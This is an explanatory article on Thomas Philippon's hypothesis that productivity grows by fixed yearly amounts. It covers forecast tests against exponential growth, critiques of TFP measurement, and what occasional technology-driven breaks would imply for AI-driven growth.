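# Thomas Philippon's Additive Growth Argument and AI-Driven Economic Growth

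## Philippon's claim that productivity grows by fixed amounts

In 2022, the economist Thomas Philippon argued that productivity growth is additive, meaning that over long periods productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year. Most growth theory assumes that it rises by a roughly constant percentage. If growth is additive, the percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises. The hypothesis has entered debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because forecasts of very fast AI-driven growth often rely on productivity gains that get larger as productivity rises.

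Philippon is a professor of finance at New York University's Stern School of Business. He studied physics and economics in France, earned a doctorate in economics at MIT in 2003 and joined Stern the same year, according to his NYU Stern faculty page, *Thomas Philippon*. Most of his research concerns financial crises, corporate investment and competition between firms, so his work on long-run growth is somewhat unusual for him.

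### Two rules for productivity growth

The quantity in dispute is total factor productivity (TFP), which means output per unit of labour and capital combined. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, starts from the standard production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α is the capital share, about 0.3. If a country doubles both its machines and its hours of work while A stays the same, output doubles. If output more than doubles, A must have risen. Economists can't observe A directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract the contributions of capital and labour, and call the remainder TFP growth. The remainder therefore includes new technology and anything else that raises output from the same inputs, such as better management or, in some data series, better schooling.

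In the textbook model, productivity (A) grows exponentially. Each year it rises by gA, where g is a constant or slowly changing percentage, so the gain is proportional to the current level. In Philippon's additive model, A rises each year by b, an amount that does not depend on the level.

For the United States, he uses TFP estimates by the economists Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat, and sets TFP to 1 in 1947. The yearly increment b is then about 0.0245, or 2.45 percent of the 1947 level. The table compares this fixed increment with compound growth of 2.45 percent a year.

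| Year | TFP, adding 0.0245 a year | Increment as a share of current TFP | TFP, compounding 2.45 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.45% | 1.00 |
| 1967 | 1.49 | 1.6% | 1.62 |
| 1987 | 1.98 | 1.2% | 2.63 |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 5.7 |

The two rules give similar results for the first twenty years but very different ones after seventy. Under the additive rule, the percentage in the third column falls because the same fixed gain is added to an ever higher level of productivity. Economists have spent decades trying to explain a "productivity slowdown" in the United States, and Philippon argues that the slowdown appears only because they expected a constant percentage.

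The last column is a foil, though. An economist who looks back over the whole period and picks the best single growth rate gets about 1.45 percent a year, and compounding at that rate also lands near 2.8 in 2019. What separates the rules then is the shape of the path. By 1983, halfway through, steady compounding at 1.45 percent would have brought TFP to about 1.68, against 1.88 on the straight line. Philippon grants that the average of 1.45 percent is correct and says it is not particularly useful, because it describes neither the early years nor the late ones. (Whether the straight line also forecasts better is a matter for the tests in the next section.)

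### Why income does not grow in a straight line

Even if TFP grows by a fixed amount each year, income per person can rise by increasing amounts because firms add capital. When TFP (A) rises, each machine earns more, so firms buy more machines until the last one earns only what it costs. If the cost of capital is constant, the production function implies that (K/L)^(1−α) is proportional to A, so capital per hour worked (K/L) is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Labour productivity, or output per hour, equals A(K/L)^α, so it is also proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).

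With α at 0.3, the exponent is about 1.43. TFP in the example multiplies by 2.76 between 1947 and 2019, so labour productivity on this path multiplies by about 4.3. Its yearly gain rises from about 3.5 to about 5.4 percent of the 1947 level, while its growth rate falls from 3.5 to about 1.3 percent. Philippon proves more generally that, in an economy that saves a fixed share of its income, the yearly gains in labour productivity increase without limit and the growth rate goes to zero.

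The model predicts continued linear growth, but much less growth than compounding would produce. With population held constant, Philippon calculates that output in 2060 would be 1.59 times its 2020 level under the additive rule and about 2 times under the exponential one.

Interest rates fall as growth slows. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, so it takes a high interest rate to persuade them. In the standard model of household saving, the long-run real interest rate equals the rate at which people discount future wellbeing plus a term proportional to the growth rate. As growth approaches zero, so does the second term, and the interest rate falls towards the discount rate. If two countries have permanently different productivity increments, the absolute gap in their living standards widens forever, even though both growth rates approach zero.

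All of this depends on which measure of technology grows linearly. Economists often write the production function as Y = K^α (ZL)^(1−α), where Z is labour-augmenting technology. The two forms describe the same economy if Z = A^(1/(1−α)), but A and Z cannot both grow linearly. If A rises by equal steps, Z rises by increasing steps. If Z rises by equal steps, labour productivity eventually does too, because it is proportional to Z in the long run, and living standards no longer rise by ever-larger amounts.

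The American data do not settle whether A or Z grows by fixed amounts. Philippon tried several versions on a series by the economist John Fernald, and two were very nearly straight lines. In one, A is linear and includes the contribution of better education. In the other, Z is linear and education counts separately, as an improvement in the quality of labour. He finds no clear statistical reason to prefer either and uses the first partly because it requires forecasting only one quantity.

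The choice makes little difference for the past, because rising education made labour productivity grow by increasing amounts either way, but it could matter a good deal for the future. Philippon concedes that if the twentieth century's gains in schooling cannot be repeated, income might grow only by equal amounts. He adds a similar caveat about talent, citing research that attributes 20 to 40 percent of growth in labour productivity over sixty years to the opening of skilled occupations to women and Black men, which an economy can do only once. If so, the measured b is too high for the long run. The model's prediction that living standards will improve by more each year is therefore less secure than its prediction that growth rates will decline.

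### Whether ideas add or multiply

Philippon summarizes the theory as new ideas adding to the stock of knowledge rather than multiplying it. In *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, a 2022 New York Times Opinion piece based on an interview with him, he contrasts knowledge with a virus. With a virus, each infected person infects several others, so the number of new cases depends on the number of existing ones. He thinks inventions mostly do not work that way.

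Defenders of exponential growth often cite the microscope, whose invention permanently sped up medical research. Philippon agrees that it did, but denies that this is exponential growth. The microscope helps chemists find new molecules, and the molecules improve health, but the chain stops there. For growth to compound, the molecules would have to help build better microscopes, which would find better molecules, and so on. He allows that a factory where each generation of robots builds a better generation would qualify. Computer chips come closer than most things, and he puts their progress somewhere between linear and exponential. He told the Times that legal services are nowhere near exponential.

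A year later, Philippon (2023) revised *Additive Growth* and restated the point in a standard model of invention, where growth comes from new varieties of product. The number of new varieties each year is the number of potential ideas times the fraction worth developing. Growth is exponential if the number of potential ideas is proportional to the number of existing varieties, and additive if it does not depend on that number. Textbooks get exponential growth from an even stronger assumption, that the supply of ideas is unlimited at constant cost. Philippon remarks that, taken literally, this means someone could have invented the iPhone in 1900 at a high enough price.

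The two assumptions give very different values to a discovery made early. Suppose researchers have one unusually good year. Under the additive rule TFP is higher ever after by the same absolute amount. Under the exponential rule it is higher ever after by the same percentage, so the absolute benefit grows without limit. (One consequence is that the case for subsidising research is weaker if growth is additive, since inventors leave less behind for later inventors to build on.)

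Philippon uses electricity to illustrate the difference between exponential and additive growth. American TFP growth sped up around 1930, as factories and homes began using electric power on a large scale. If growth were exponential and the acceleration had come in 1910, TFP would have grown at 3.3 percent a year instead of 1 percent for those twenty years, and would be 58 percent higher today. Output per hour would be about double once capital had adjusted, which Philippon finds wildly implausible. If growth were additive, with TFP set to 1 in 1890, the earlier acceleration would have raised the annual gain from 0.017 to 0.057 for twenty years. That would add 0.8 to a present level of about 8, or 10 percent, and output per hour would be about 15 percent higher.

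The exercise is a weaker argument than it appears, although the result does look implausible. Both calculations give the economy twenty extra years of fast growth. If the same inventions had only arrived sooner and led to nothing further, the slower history would have caught up, and TFP today would be the same under either rule. The two sides disagree about how much further progress would have followed, and the thought experiment leaves that to the reader's intuition.

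David Weil, an economist at Brown University, made the opposing case to the Times. In his example, an invention makes people 5 percent more productive, and the next inventor works in a better laboratory because of it. He is claiming both that inventions raise productivity by a percentage and that they help later research. The microscope argument addresses only the second claim. The first holds for a tool that saves a machinist one hour in twenty. It saves that hour whether the machinist makes ten parts an hour or thirty, so it adds three times as many parts for the faster worker. A steady supply of such inventions would produce exponential growth even if none of them helped anyone invent anything.

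Philippon can answer this only with data. If inventions arrive at a steady rate and each raises productivity by the same percentage, the yearly increment should grow as TFP rises. Philippon (January 2023) tested this on American data for 1947 to 2019 in an earlier revision of *Additive Growth*. He assumed that the average yearly increment over a decade is proportional to A^φ, where A is TFP, and estimated φ. A value of 1 means exponential growth and a value of 0 means additive growth. The estimate was 0.01 with a standard error of 0.16, which is strong evidence against 1 and somewhat weaker evidence against one half.

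That is strong evidence against a steady stream of 5 percent inventions in the postwar United States, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a single invention. The regression contains no measure of research effort, and φ combines any help that old ideas give to new ones with any added difficulty of the remaining problems. Weil could be right about the better laboratory if the problems studied in it are also harder. The record would then show equal increments because a year's inventions raised productivity by 2.45 percent in 1947 and only 0.9 percent by 2019. In a related objection, Weil accepts that the straight line may fit but sees no reason for the pace of invention to stay fixed when the amount of research and the difficulty of the science both vary.

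Evidence from individual firms suggests that a shrinking supply of inventions is not the only reason growth has slowed. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms' patents per unit of research spending have increased on average. Firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship has held fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined. However, patents are a rough count of ideas, and the study does not test the additive rule.

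Philippon's position has become more careful since 2022. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) repeat that ideas add and do not multiply, but say this does not rule out research at one firm helping another, especially a later one. They place φ near zero for the economy as a whole, but not necessarily for each firm. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they call American TFP growth "conditionally additive", meaning that, given what is known today, the best forecast of the next increment does not scale with the level of TFP. This can be true whether a typical invention adds a fixed amount or a percentage.

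## How well the additive model fits and forecasts productivity

In 2022, Philippon began testing the additive model with two imaginary forecasters in 1983 who know American TFP from 1947 up to that year. One fits a constant growth rate and the other fits a straight line, and both predict TFP for 1984 to 2019. The straight line stays close to actual TFP, while the constant growth rate gives forecasts that are far too high. By 1983, TFP had reached about 1.88 times its 1947 level. Another 36 years of the same percentage growth would have taken it to roughly 3.5 times the 1947 level, but it reached about 2.8 times.

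Over 1947–1983, the exponential and additive curves fit about equally well. Philippon therefore insists on out-of-sample tests, which compare forecasts with data the forecaster has not seen. Jones and colleagues calculate how many years ahead the forecasts must extend to distinguish the two models. Suppose TFP starts at 1, grows by 2 percent in the first year, and is measured with 1 percent noise. After t years, the exponential forecast is e^(0.02t) and the additive forecast is 1 + 0.02t, a gap of roughly (0.02t)²/2. This gap reaches twice the size of the noise after about ten years.

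### Rolling forecasts

A forecast from a single year could succeed by luck, so Philippon also made a new forecast every year. Each year's estimate of the trend is 95 percent of the previous estimate plus 5 percent of the latest change, which makes it about as responsive as a twenty-year moving average. The additive version applies this rule to yearly increments and the exponential version to yearly growth rates, so both can adjust when growth speeds up or slows down.

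The table shows the root mean square error as a fraction of average TFP over the period. This is a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight. The postwar US figures come from Philippon's June 2023 revision and the rest from the 2022 paper.

| Data | Years ahead | Additive error | Exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1890–2019 | 10 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| US, 1890–2019 | 20 | 0.145 | 0.209 |
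| US, 1947–2019 | 10 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| US, 1947–2019 | 20 | 0.069 | 0.112 |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 | 0.130 | 0.171 |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 0.102 | 0.162 |

On the long US series, the exponential model's forecast errors are about a quarter larger than the additive model's at ten years and 44 percent larger at twenty. After several years of strong growth, the exponential model predicts a decade or two of compounding that doesn't happen. The additive forecasts are still more accurate if the trend estimate adapts twice as fast.

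To test whether the postwar American result could be due to chance, Philippon simulated 5,000 artificial 73-year histories in which growth was exponential. The additive forecasts beat the exponential ones in about a quarter of these histories, but by as much as in the real data in only 2 percent. That share was 4 percent among histories in which growth happened to be slower in the second half. The simulations assume a constant average growth rate with independent yearly shocks. If the true growth rate drifts, large additive wins would presumably occur by chance more often, so these results are evidence mainly against the strictest form of exponential growth.

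The additive forecasts also had smaller errors in every one of the 23 countries. This is weaker evidence than 23 independent confirmations, because many of these countries spent the postwar decades catching up with the United States, and standard theories of catch-up already predict that growth slows as a country nears the frontier. Taiwan, from a separate dataset, is a more striking case, since its TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 and still followed something close to a straight line. Philippon suggests that growth in countries behind the frontier may be limited by how quickly people can put existing ideas to use. If that is right, Taiwan's linear growth is little evidence of whether new ideas add to productivity or multiply it.

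### The slowdown in America and in Europe

The next table, from the 2022 paper, gives average yearly TFP increments, with American TFP in 1947 as the unit throughout.

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |

The American increments imply that productivity grew by about 1.6 percent a year in the earlier period and 1.1 percent in the later one. But the absolute yearly gain rose slightly, so growth did not slow by the additive standard.

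The euro area did slow down, even by this standard. Its increments were well above the American ones while it caught up, then fell by more than half and ended well below them. Japan followed the same course. Philippon argues that the drop goes beyond what the end of catch-up would produce. He sees this as a practical advantage of the additive benchmark: measured in percentages, almost every rich country has disappointed, whereas the increments separate Denmark and Sweden, which kept pace with the United States, from countries that didn't. (He split the data at 1991 because the euro area's TFP was then at its highest relative to America's, a choice that makes the contrast look as sharp as possible.)

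The European and Japanese figures are also a problem for the additive model if b is supposed to be constant, because the increment fell by more than half. The additive forecasts beat the exponential ones in these places partly because the exponential model predicted growing increments while the actual ones were shrinking. The European record therefore shows that exponential growth is a bad description, but it gives much less support to linear growth.

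### The 2026 Bayesian test

In their 2026 paper, Jones and colleagues compare probabilities as well as errors. In their additive model, this year's TFP is last year's TFP plus an increment b and noise, and b drifts a little at random from year to year. In their exponential model, the growth rate drifts in the same way. They estimate the usual size of the noise and the drift from American data for 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942–1946. Then, for each year, they estimate the current value of b or the growth rate using only data up to that year.

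From each starting year, they simulate many possible futures, which yields a probability distribution for TFP ten years later. The score for that year is the logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the model gave to the TFP that actually occurred. Confident mistakes score badly, and so do forecasts that spread the probability too widely. Call the additive model's total lead in these scores D. The weight on the additive model is then

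w = 0.1 e^(γD) / (0.1 e^(γD) + 0.9)

The 0.9 is the starting weight on the exponential model, which leaves 0.1 for the additive model. In ordinary Bayesian updating, γ is 1, and a lead of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.25 because neither model is exactly true and noise alone can easily produce a lead of that size. With this setting, the additive model needs a lead of 20 to raise its weight from 0.1 to about 0.94.

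The weight on the additive model stays close to 0.1 until about the 1970s, then climbs, dips briefly in the 2000s and finishes near 1. Growth before the First World War was too slow for the two models' forecasts to diverge much, and neither model predicted the acceleration of the 1930s. With data only for 1909 to 1949, the weights hardly move from where they started. Those are the years that Robert Solow, who founded modern growth accounting, had available in 1957, so Jones and colleagues consider his choice of exponential growth reasonable for its time.

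One weakness of adding up the scores is that successive ten-year forecasts overlap. A surprise in 1974 spoils the forecasts made in each of the ten preceding years, so the sum counts it up to ten times. Setting γ to 0.25 only partly corrects for this. With γ at 0.1, a lead of 20 would bring the weight to about 0.45. But Philippon's 2023 version had already handled the overlap properly by computing the joint probability of all the forecasts, and the additive model still finished with a weight of about 1 at every horizon longer than one year.

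Another problem is that the scores depend on each model's assumptions about noise as well as its trend. The standard deviation of American TFP growth was 4.9 percent before the Second World War and 1.5 percent after it. Measured as absolute changes, volatility was about the same in both periods, which Philippon counts as a further success for the additive model. Because percentage volatility fell, an exponential model with constant percentage noise will give too wide a range of forecasts for recent decades, which lowers its score even if its trend is right. Jones and colleagues therefore let the size of the noise change three times in both models, and the final weight on the additive model was still near 1. They also compared the central forecasts alone. The mean squared error was 0.068 for the additive model and 0.158 for the exponential one, so the additive model's advantage can't come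 only from the volatility.

The result also holds at five- and fifteen-year horizons, and when the trend changes suddenly a few times instead of drifting continuously. One variant allows two changes in the exponential trend but only one in the additive trend.

### What the test cannot rule out

A weight near 1 shows only that the additive model is strongly favored over the exponential model, the sole alternative in the comparison. Jones and colleagues concede that they could not reject models with weaker convexity, in which TFP curves upward less sharply than it does under compounding. They claim only that the straight line is a useful approximation and that the data rule out the strong curvature of exponential growth.

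The tests are much better evidence that percentage growth declines than that increments are exactly constant. If the yearly increment were proportional to the cube root of TFP, for example, doubling TFP would raise the increment by 26 percent. If TFP followed such a path from 1 in 1947 to 2.76 in 2019, it would be about 1.81 in 1983, compared with 1.88 on a straight line. That difference is smaller than the additive model's own typical error at ten years. The two paths also stay close over the next few decades. By 2060, the curved path reaches about 4.0 and the straight line about 3.8, while compounding at 1.45 percent gives 5.0.

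### Professional forecasters

Professional forecasters have reason to be accurate, even if that means departing from textbook assumptions. Jones and colleagues therefore collected ten-year forecasts of American labour productivity from the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, and forecasts over six to eleven years from the president's Council of Economic Advisers. They converted these into TFP forecasts and calculated how probable they were under each model. For the survey, the weight on the additive model ends close to 1. For the Council, it nearly reaches 1, then falls after the unusually optimistic forecasts of 2017 to 2021. Where the additive model and the survey disagreed, the model was more accurate, especially between 2010 and 2020.

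The additive model's accuracy is more informative than the survey result. Survey respondents give an average percentage growth rate, and additive and exponential growth hardly differ over ten years if they start from the same rate. Growth of 1.2 percent a year raises TFP by 12.7 percent if it compounds and by 12 percent if it doesn't. A forecaster could believe in exponential growth, lower the rate every few years, and still look additive in this test. Philippon anticipated this objection in 2022, writing that if an exponential forecast works only because someone keeps revising it downward to imitate a straight line, that only shows the exponential benchmark is useless. This is a fair point about forecasting, but it doesn't show that the forecasters have an additive theory of growth, even implicitly.

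### Other countries, and a narrower claim

The February 2026 draft repeats the exercise for the 23 countries, using data from 1950 to 2022. Jones and colleagues write that the additive model forecasts better everywhere except Ireland, where multinational firms distort GDP and the results depend heavily on whether one uses GDP or national income. But in their table of errors, the exception is Greece. The table gives the additive model's error as a fraction of the exponential model's, so a figure below 1 means the additive model forecasts better. Greece, at 1.592, is the only country above 1, while Ireland's figure is 0.577, almost the same as America's 0.572. Greece and Ireland are next to each other in the table, so someone may have swapped the two rows. Either way, the additive model forecasts worse in one country out of 23, but the draft is not a reliable source for which one.

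For China, the weights never converge on either model. Its TFP went from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980 and sped up again between 2000 and 2010. Jones and colleagues compare China in 1980 with the United States in 1930. In both cases the increment jumped, and for decades afterwards the data could not show whether the new path was straight or curved.

The claim has narrowed over successive versions of the paper. Philippon released *Additive Growth* as a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper in April 2022 and revised it several times. The 2022 and 2023 versions state that TFP growth "is not exponential" and that the additive model outperforms the exponential one in every country with data. The February 2026 draft says "most countries", although its abstract still reports strong evidence "across countries and time periods". In the July 2026 NBER working paper, Jones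 and colleagues confine the strong claim to the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive". They say only that the international series are consistent with the additive model and not with the exponential one. Given the results for China and the euro area, this narrower claim summarizes the evidence better.

### Whether TFP is the right thing to measure

All of these tests take TFP as given, which several early readers questioned. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asked in an April 2022 blog post whether TFP is "a real thing" or a residual that rests on an arbitrary line between innovation and investment. More of today's innovation may reach firms inside the machines they buy, in which case statisticians would credit it to capital, and measured TFP growth would slow even if technological progress didn't. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Have we been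 thinking about economic growth all wrong?* (2022), similarly complained that TFP and technology can each change without the other, and recalled that the economist Moses Abramovitz had called the residual a measure of our ignorance. The Economist, in *Why long-term economic growth often disappoints* (2022), added that capital has no natural unit. Economists can count hours of work, but to add oil rigs to pharmaceutical patents they have to price both, and any error in the prices ends up in TFP.

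Output per hour provides a partial answer, because it can be measured without valuing any capital. Philippon repeated the 1983 exercise for output per hour, combining a straight line for TFP with a forecast of capital per hour. The result tracked actual output per hour well up to 2019, while a constant growth rate fitted directly to output per hour overshot. This also weakens Cowen's suggestion. Output per hour includes innovation whether it is counted under TFP or capital, so it should have kept compounding if innovation had only moved from one to the other, but it did not. Part of the objection remains, because a straight line in a residual can't be used to identify what produced it. These tests are therefore not enough evidence to go from "TFP adds" to "ideas add".

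Fernald's TFP series for American business is nearly linear when TFP includes education, but it bends slightly when education is removed. The average yearly increment drops from 2.76 to 2.11 percent of the 1947 level. The fitted trend in these increments also declines, from about 2.6 percent at the start to 1.6 percent at the end, although the data are too noisy to rule out constant increments. Philippon acknowledges that growth in this version is somewhat less than linear. The series doesn't support exponential growth, because its percentage growth rate fell from around 2 percent in the early 1950s to 0.5 percent after 2010, a decline far too large to attribute to noise.

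Cowen's other worry was that GDP, unlike TFP, looks exponential in advanced economies, at least until recently. On a logarithmic scale, American income per person since 1890 lies close to a straight line, and textbooks often print that chart as proof of steady exponential growth. Philippon replies that a good fit to past data can't show which model is right. A quadratic curve fits the same series slightly better than an exponential one. By the end of the period, the exponential curve is off by about $8,000 per person, or 13 percent of actual income, which the logarithmic scale makes hard to see. The quadratic has an extra parameter, so its slightly better fit is weak evidence for it, and Philippon concludes only that income curves upward, which his own model also predicts.

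Independent work on income per person also provides evidence against exponential growth. Six years before Philippon's paper, Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, compared straight lines with exponential curves for GDP per person in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013. The straight line fitted better in most of them, and where the exponential curve did better, the margin was small. The study does not replicate Philippon's, because it measures income rather than TFP, and it relies on the kind of in-sample fit that he dismisses. Linear growth is also a larger departure from exponential growth than his model implies, since in his model yearly gains in output per hour keep growing. Part of the difference may be due to the fall in hours per worker that Lange and colleagues note in Europe, which would hold down income per person even while output per hour curved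 upward.

No single straight line fits productivity over several centuries. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, found the twentieth-century evidence for linear growth compelling in The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*. But he pointed out that both TFP and GDP have grown faster than linearly over longer periods. The additive model can fit that record only if the increment occasionally jumps.

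## What the additive model implies for AI, and what Philippon has said

Philippon dates these jumps to about 1650, 1830 and 1930. He links them to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which change production across most of the economy. Under the additive model, AI's effect on growth depends mostly on whether it causes another jump. Growth stays slow and gradually gets slower without one, but a jump as large as that of the 1930s would make TFP grow about four times as fast as it does now.

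### The breaks of 1650, 1830 and 1930

The evidence for a break, or lasting change in the yearly increment, is strongest around 1930. Philippon ran a standard statistical test for breaks on American TFP from 1890 to 2019 and found one, most likely in 1933, although any date from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War would fit. The increment rose from 0.017 to 0.057 a year (with TFP at 1 in 1890), which is the jump in his electricity example. The main inventions, electric power and the internal combustion engine, were decades old by then. Philippon follows the economist Robert Gordon in explaining the delay by follow-on inventions, such as better aircraft and better machinery to use the new supply of power.

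No TFP series exists for earlier centuries, so Philippon builds a proxy from British income per person. He raises income to the power of two-thirds, which recovers TFP if hours worked per person are stable and the capital share is always one-third, assumptions he calls heroic. With its 1890 level set to 1, the proxy is flat at 0.4 until 1650. It then rises by 0.0014 a year until 1830, and by 0.0058 a year from 1830 to the First World War.

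In the New York Times interview, *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, Philippon attributed the first break to advances in agriculture and cottage industries, the second to steam power and iron-making, and the third to electrification and the internal combustion engine. The first break is the least certain because it comes about a century before the usual date of the Industrial Revolution and the British data don't include hours worked. Families who took up spinning and weaving at home may have worked more, which would raise income per person without raising productivity. Philippon acknowledges this possibility.

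Adding breaks can also explain away almost any model's failures, as the Times noted. Philippon defends his breaks by arguing that each has a plausible cause. That is reasonable for 1830 and 1930, but it leaves out technologies that could plausibly have caused a break and didn't, such as computers. Economists commonly count computers as a general-purpose technology, yet Philippon's test finds no second American break. When Jones and colleagues allowed the additive model two breaks, they found a clear one in the 1930s and much weaker evidence for another. So AI could be a general-purpose technology and still leave the increment roughly unchanged.

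Philippon speculates that the effect of a break may fade, which would be one way to reconcile computers with his account. The weak productivity growth of the late 1970s would then reflect the fading effect of electrification, and the recovery that began in the late 1980s would reflect information technology. If so, each new technology partly replaces the lost contribution of the last, and a constant increment already depends on something like AI coming along.

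### A rule for when the increment changes

In the 2022 paper, Philippon combines steady increments and occasional breaks in one rule. TFP rises by b each year, and b for the following year is

- b again, with probability 1 − p
- ξA, with probability p

where A is current TFP and ξ is the size of the reset. The expected gain in TFP is therefore (1 − p)b + pξ̄A, where ξ̄ is the average reset. If p is 0, growth is purely additive. If p is 1, the increment is proportional to TFP every year, and growth is exponential.

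Philippon puts p, the probability of a break in a given year, at 0.5 to 1 percent, which fits three breaks in about 370 years. That implies a 10 to 18 percent chance of at least one break in any twenty-year period. This base rate doesn't account for any evidence about AI. Someone who already thinks AI resembles electricity should use a higher number, but the rule doesn't determine how much higher.

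The resets were 0.35 percent of TFP in 1650, 0.82 percent in 1830 and 3.26 percent around 1930. Philippon scales them by TFP because he thinks a general-purpose technology may complement a large share of existing technologies. If an electric motor improves most of the machines a factory already has, the gain depends on how productive those machines already were. Philippon therefore concedes part of David Weil's objection, that some inventions raise productivity by a percentage. In his account, these inventions matter most in the very long run.

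The concession also changes the long-run forecast. The additive model's growth rate falls to zero only if no more breaks occur. Suppose instead that they keep arriving at Philippon's odds and that the average reset equals the average of the past three. Expected TFP then eventually compounds at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 percent a year. (This is a calculation from his rule, and he doesn't make it himself.)

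Three resets are very few to generalise from, and two of them would not raise growth today. The American increment is now about 0.84 percent of TFP. A reset of 0.82 percent, as in 1830, would leave growth almost unchanged, and one of 0.35 percent would cut it by more than half. The rule allows a reset to lower growth, although Philippon presumably did not intend that. Only the 1930s reset is a precedent for a large acceleration from the present rate.

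The 3.26 percent figure is probably too low. If TFP was 1.75 in 1933 and rose by 0.057 a year, it would have reached about 6.7 in 2019, but Philippon puts it at around 8. Jones and colleagues estimate an increment of about 0.07 since 1950, which would bring the 2019 level much closer to 8. With that increment, the reset would be about 4 percent of TFP instead of 3.26 percent.

### What a break caused by AI would do to growth

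The next table shows calculations from the model, not forecasts by Philippon. They start in 2026, use his increment of 0.0245 in units of 1947 TFP, and assume that firms add capital as fast as productivity warrants, which makes output per hour grow 1.43 times as fast as TFP. The break applies the 3.26 percent reset of the 1930s to today's TFP.

| Years from 2026 | TFP growth, no break | TFP growth, break | Output per hour growth, no break | Output per hour growth, break | Output per hour (2026 = 1), no break | Output per hour (2026 = 1), break |
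|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83% | 3.26% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.77% | 2.46% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.72% | 1.97% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| 31 | 0.66% | 1.62% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1.39 | 2.71 |

Over about twenty years, output per hour would double with the break and rise by a quarter without it. After the reset, the increment is fixed again, so the growth rate starts falling immediately. It halves once TFP has doubled, which takes 1/0.0326, or about 31 years. If TFP growth were reset to 4 percent, growth in output per hour would start at about 5.7 percent and halve in 25 years.

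A real break would look smoother. Jones and colleagues' estimate of the American increment climbs from about 0.02 in the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, partly because their method detects changes with a delay. Firms also need years to build the capital that higher productivity justifies. If an AI break followed a similar course, growth in output per hour might never reach the 4.7 percent in the first row, though the later gains could still be large.

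None of this comes near explosive growth, which usually means output growing by 30 percent or more a year. To reach 30 percent with constant hours of work, the reset would have to be about 20 percent of TFP, six times that of the 1930s. The model allows this because its rule doesn't limit ξ, but the growth rate would still halve within about five years. For growth to stay at 30 percent, or to accelerate, large resets would have to come one after another, and the additive description would then no longer be useful.

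### Philippon's own remarks on AI

Philippon mentions AI in the 2022 paper while discussing where exponential growth might be possible. He finds it hard to think of examples outside computer manufacturing, and writes that exponential growth in services "seems all but impossible short of a true AI revolution."

Philippon told the Times that the breaks were like shifting a car into a higher gear. The changes around 1930 were so large that they amounted to two shifts, into third gear and then fourth. He said it remained to be seen whether AI would be "the fifth gear".

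The two remarks describe different possibilities. A fifth gear would be another break, after which TFP would rise by larger but still fixed amounts, as in the table above. The "true AI revolution" would make services an exception to the additive model, because gains there would start to build on themselves. Philippon leaves both possibilities open and doesn't say how likely either is, or what an AI system would have to do to count as a revolution.

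Both remarks date from 2022, and the paper came out months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The February 2026 draft with Jones and López-Salido does not discuss AI, and its data end in 2022. Philippon has made no known statement, in English or French, forecasting that AI's effect on growth will be modest. People who cite him for that view are inferring it from the model, and they must also assume that AI will not cause a break.

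In an email to the Times, Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw called Philippon's approach "clever", without fully endorsing it, and said it suggests that growth rates will not return to their past levels. He compared this pessimistic conclusion to Gordon's view. But Gordon argues specifically that information technology is less transformative than earlier inventions, while the additive model predicts falling growth rates between breaks whatever the next technology is.

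### Recent productivity and the 2026 forecasts

For the 2020s, the no-break model predicts growth in American output per hour of about 1.2 percent a year. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson expects an average of 1.8 percent, more than 60 percent above the previous decade's rate, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. He reasons that AI is a general-purpose technology that also speeds up discovery. He expected the gains to take time, and thought measured productivity might even dip first, because companies have to invest heavily in reorganising their work. He sees signs in the updated American figures for 2025 that the transition is now under way.

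The Harvard economist Jason Furman is more cautious in *Les deux moteurs du boom de l'IA* (2026), a French translation of his essay on the AI boom. He wrote in November that signs of productivity gains from AI had begun to appear, but were small and debatable. The effects on demand were clearer. In his simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because much of the equipment is imported. Adding the boom in share prices brought the total to about 0.6 percent. Such spending can raise GDP without changing TFP, so fast GDP growth during a construction boom is poor evidence of a break.

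Furman sees no break yet as large as the 1930s reset. A smaller one could easily be under way unnoticed. Jones and colleagues estimate the random yearly variation in American TFP at about 0.069, almost exactly the size of the increment. Brynjolfsson's 1.8 percent would require an increment about 50 percent larger than it is now. If the variation is independent from year to year, that change would take roughly fifteen years to become distinguishable from noise at two standard errors. A sudden reset of 3.26 percent would be visible within a year or two.

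Most past breaks were slow to show up in the data. Philippon estimates that a statistician living through the 1830 break would not have recognised it until about 1850. The additive and exponential models both missed the 1930s break, so their forecasts for the 1950s were too low. A few years of AI-era data are therefore weak evidence against a modest break, and even weaker if Brynjolfsson is right that measured productivity dips before it rises.

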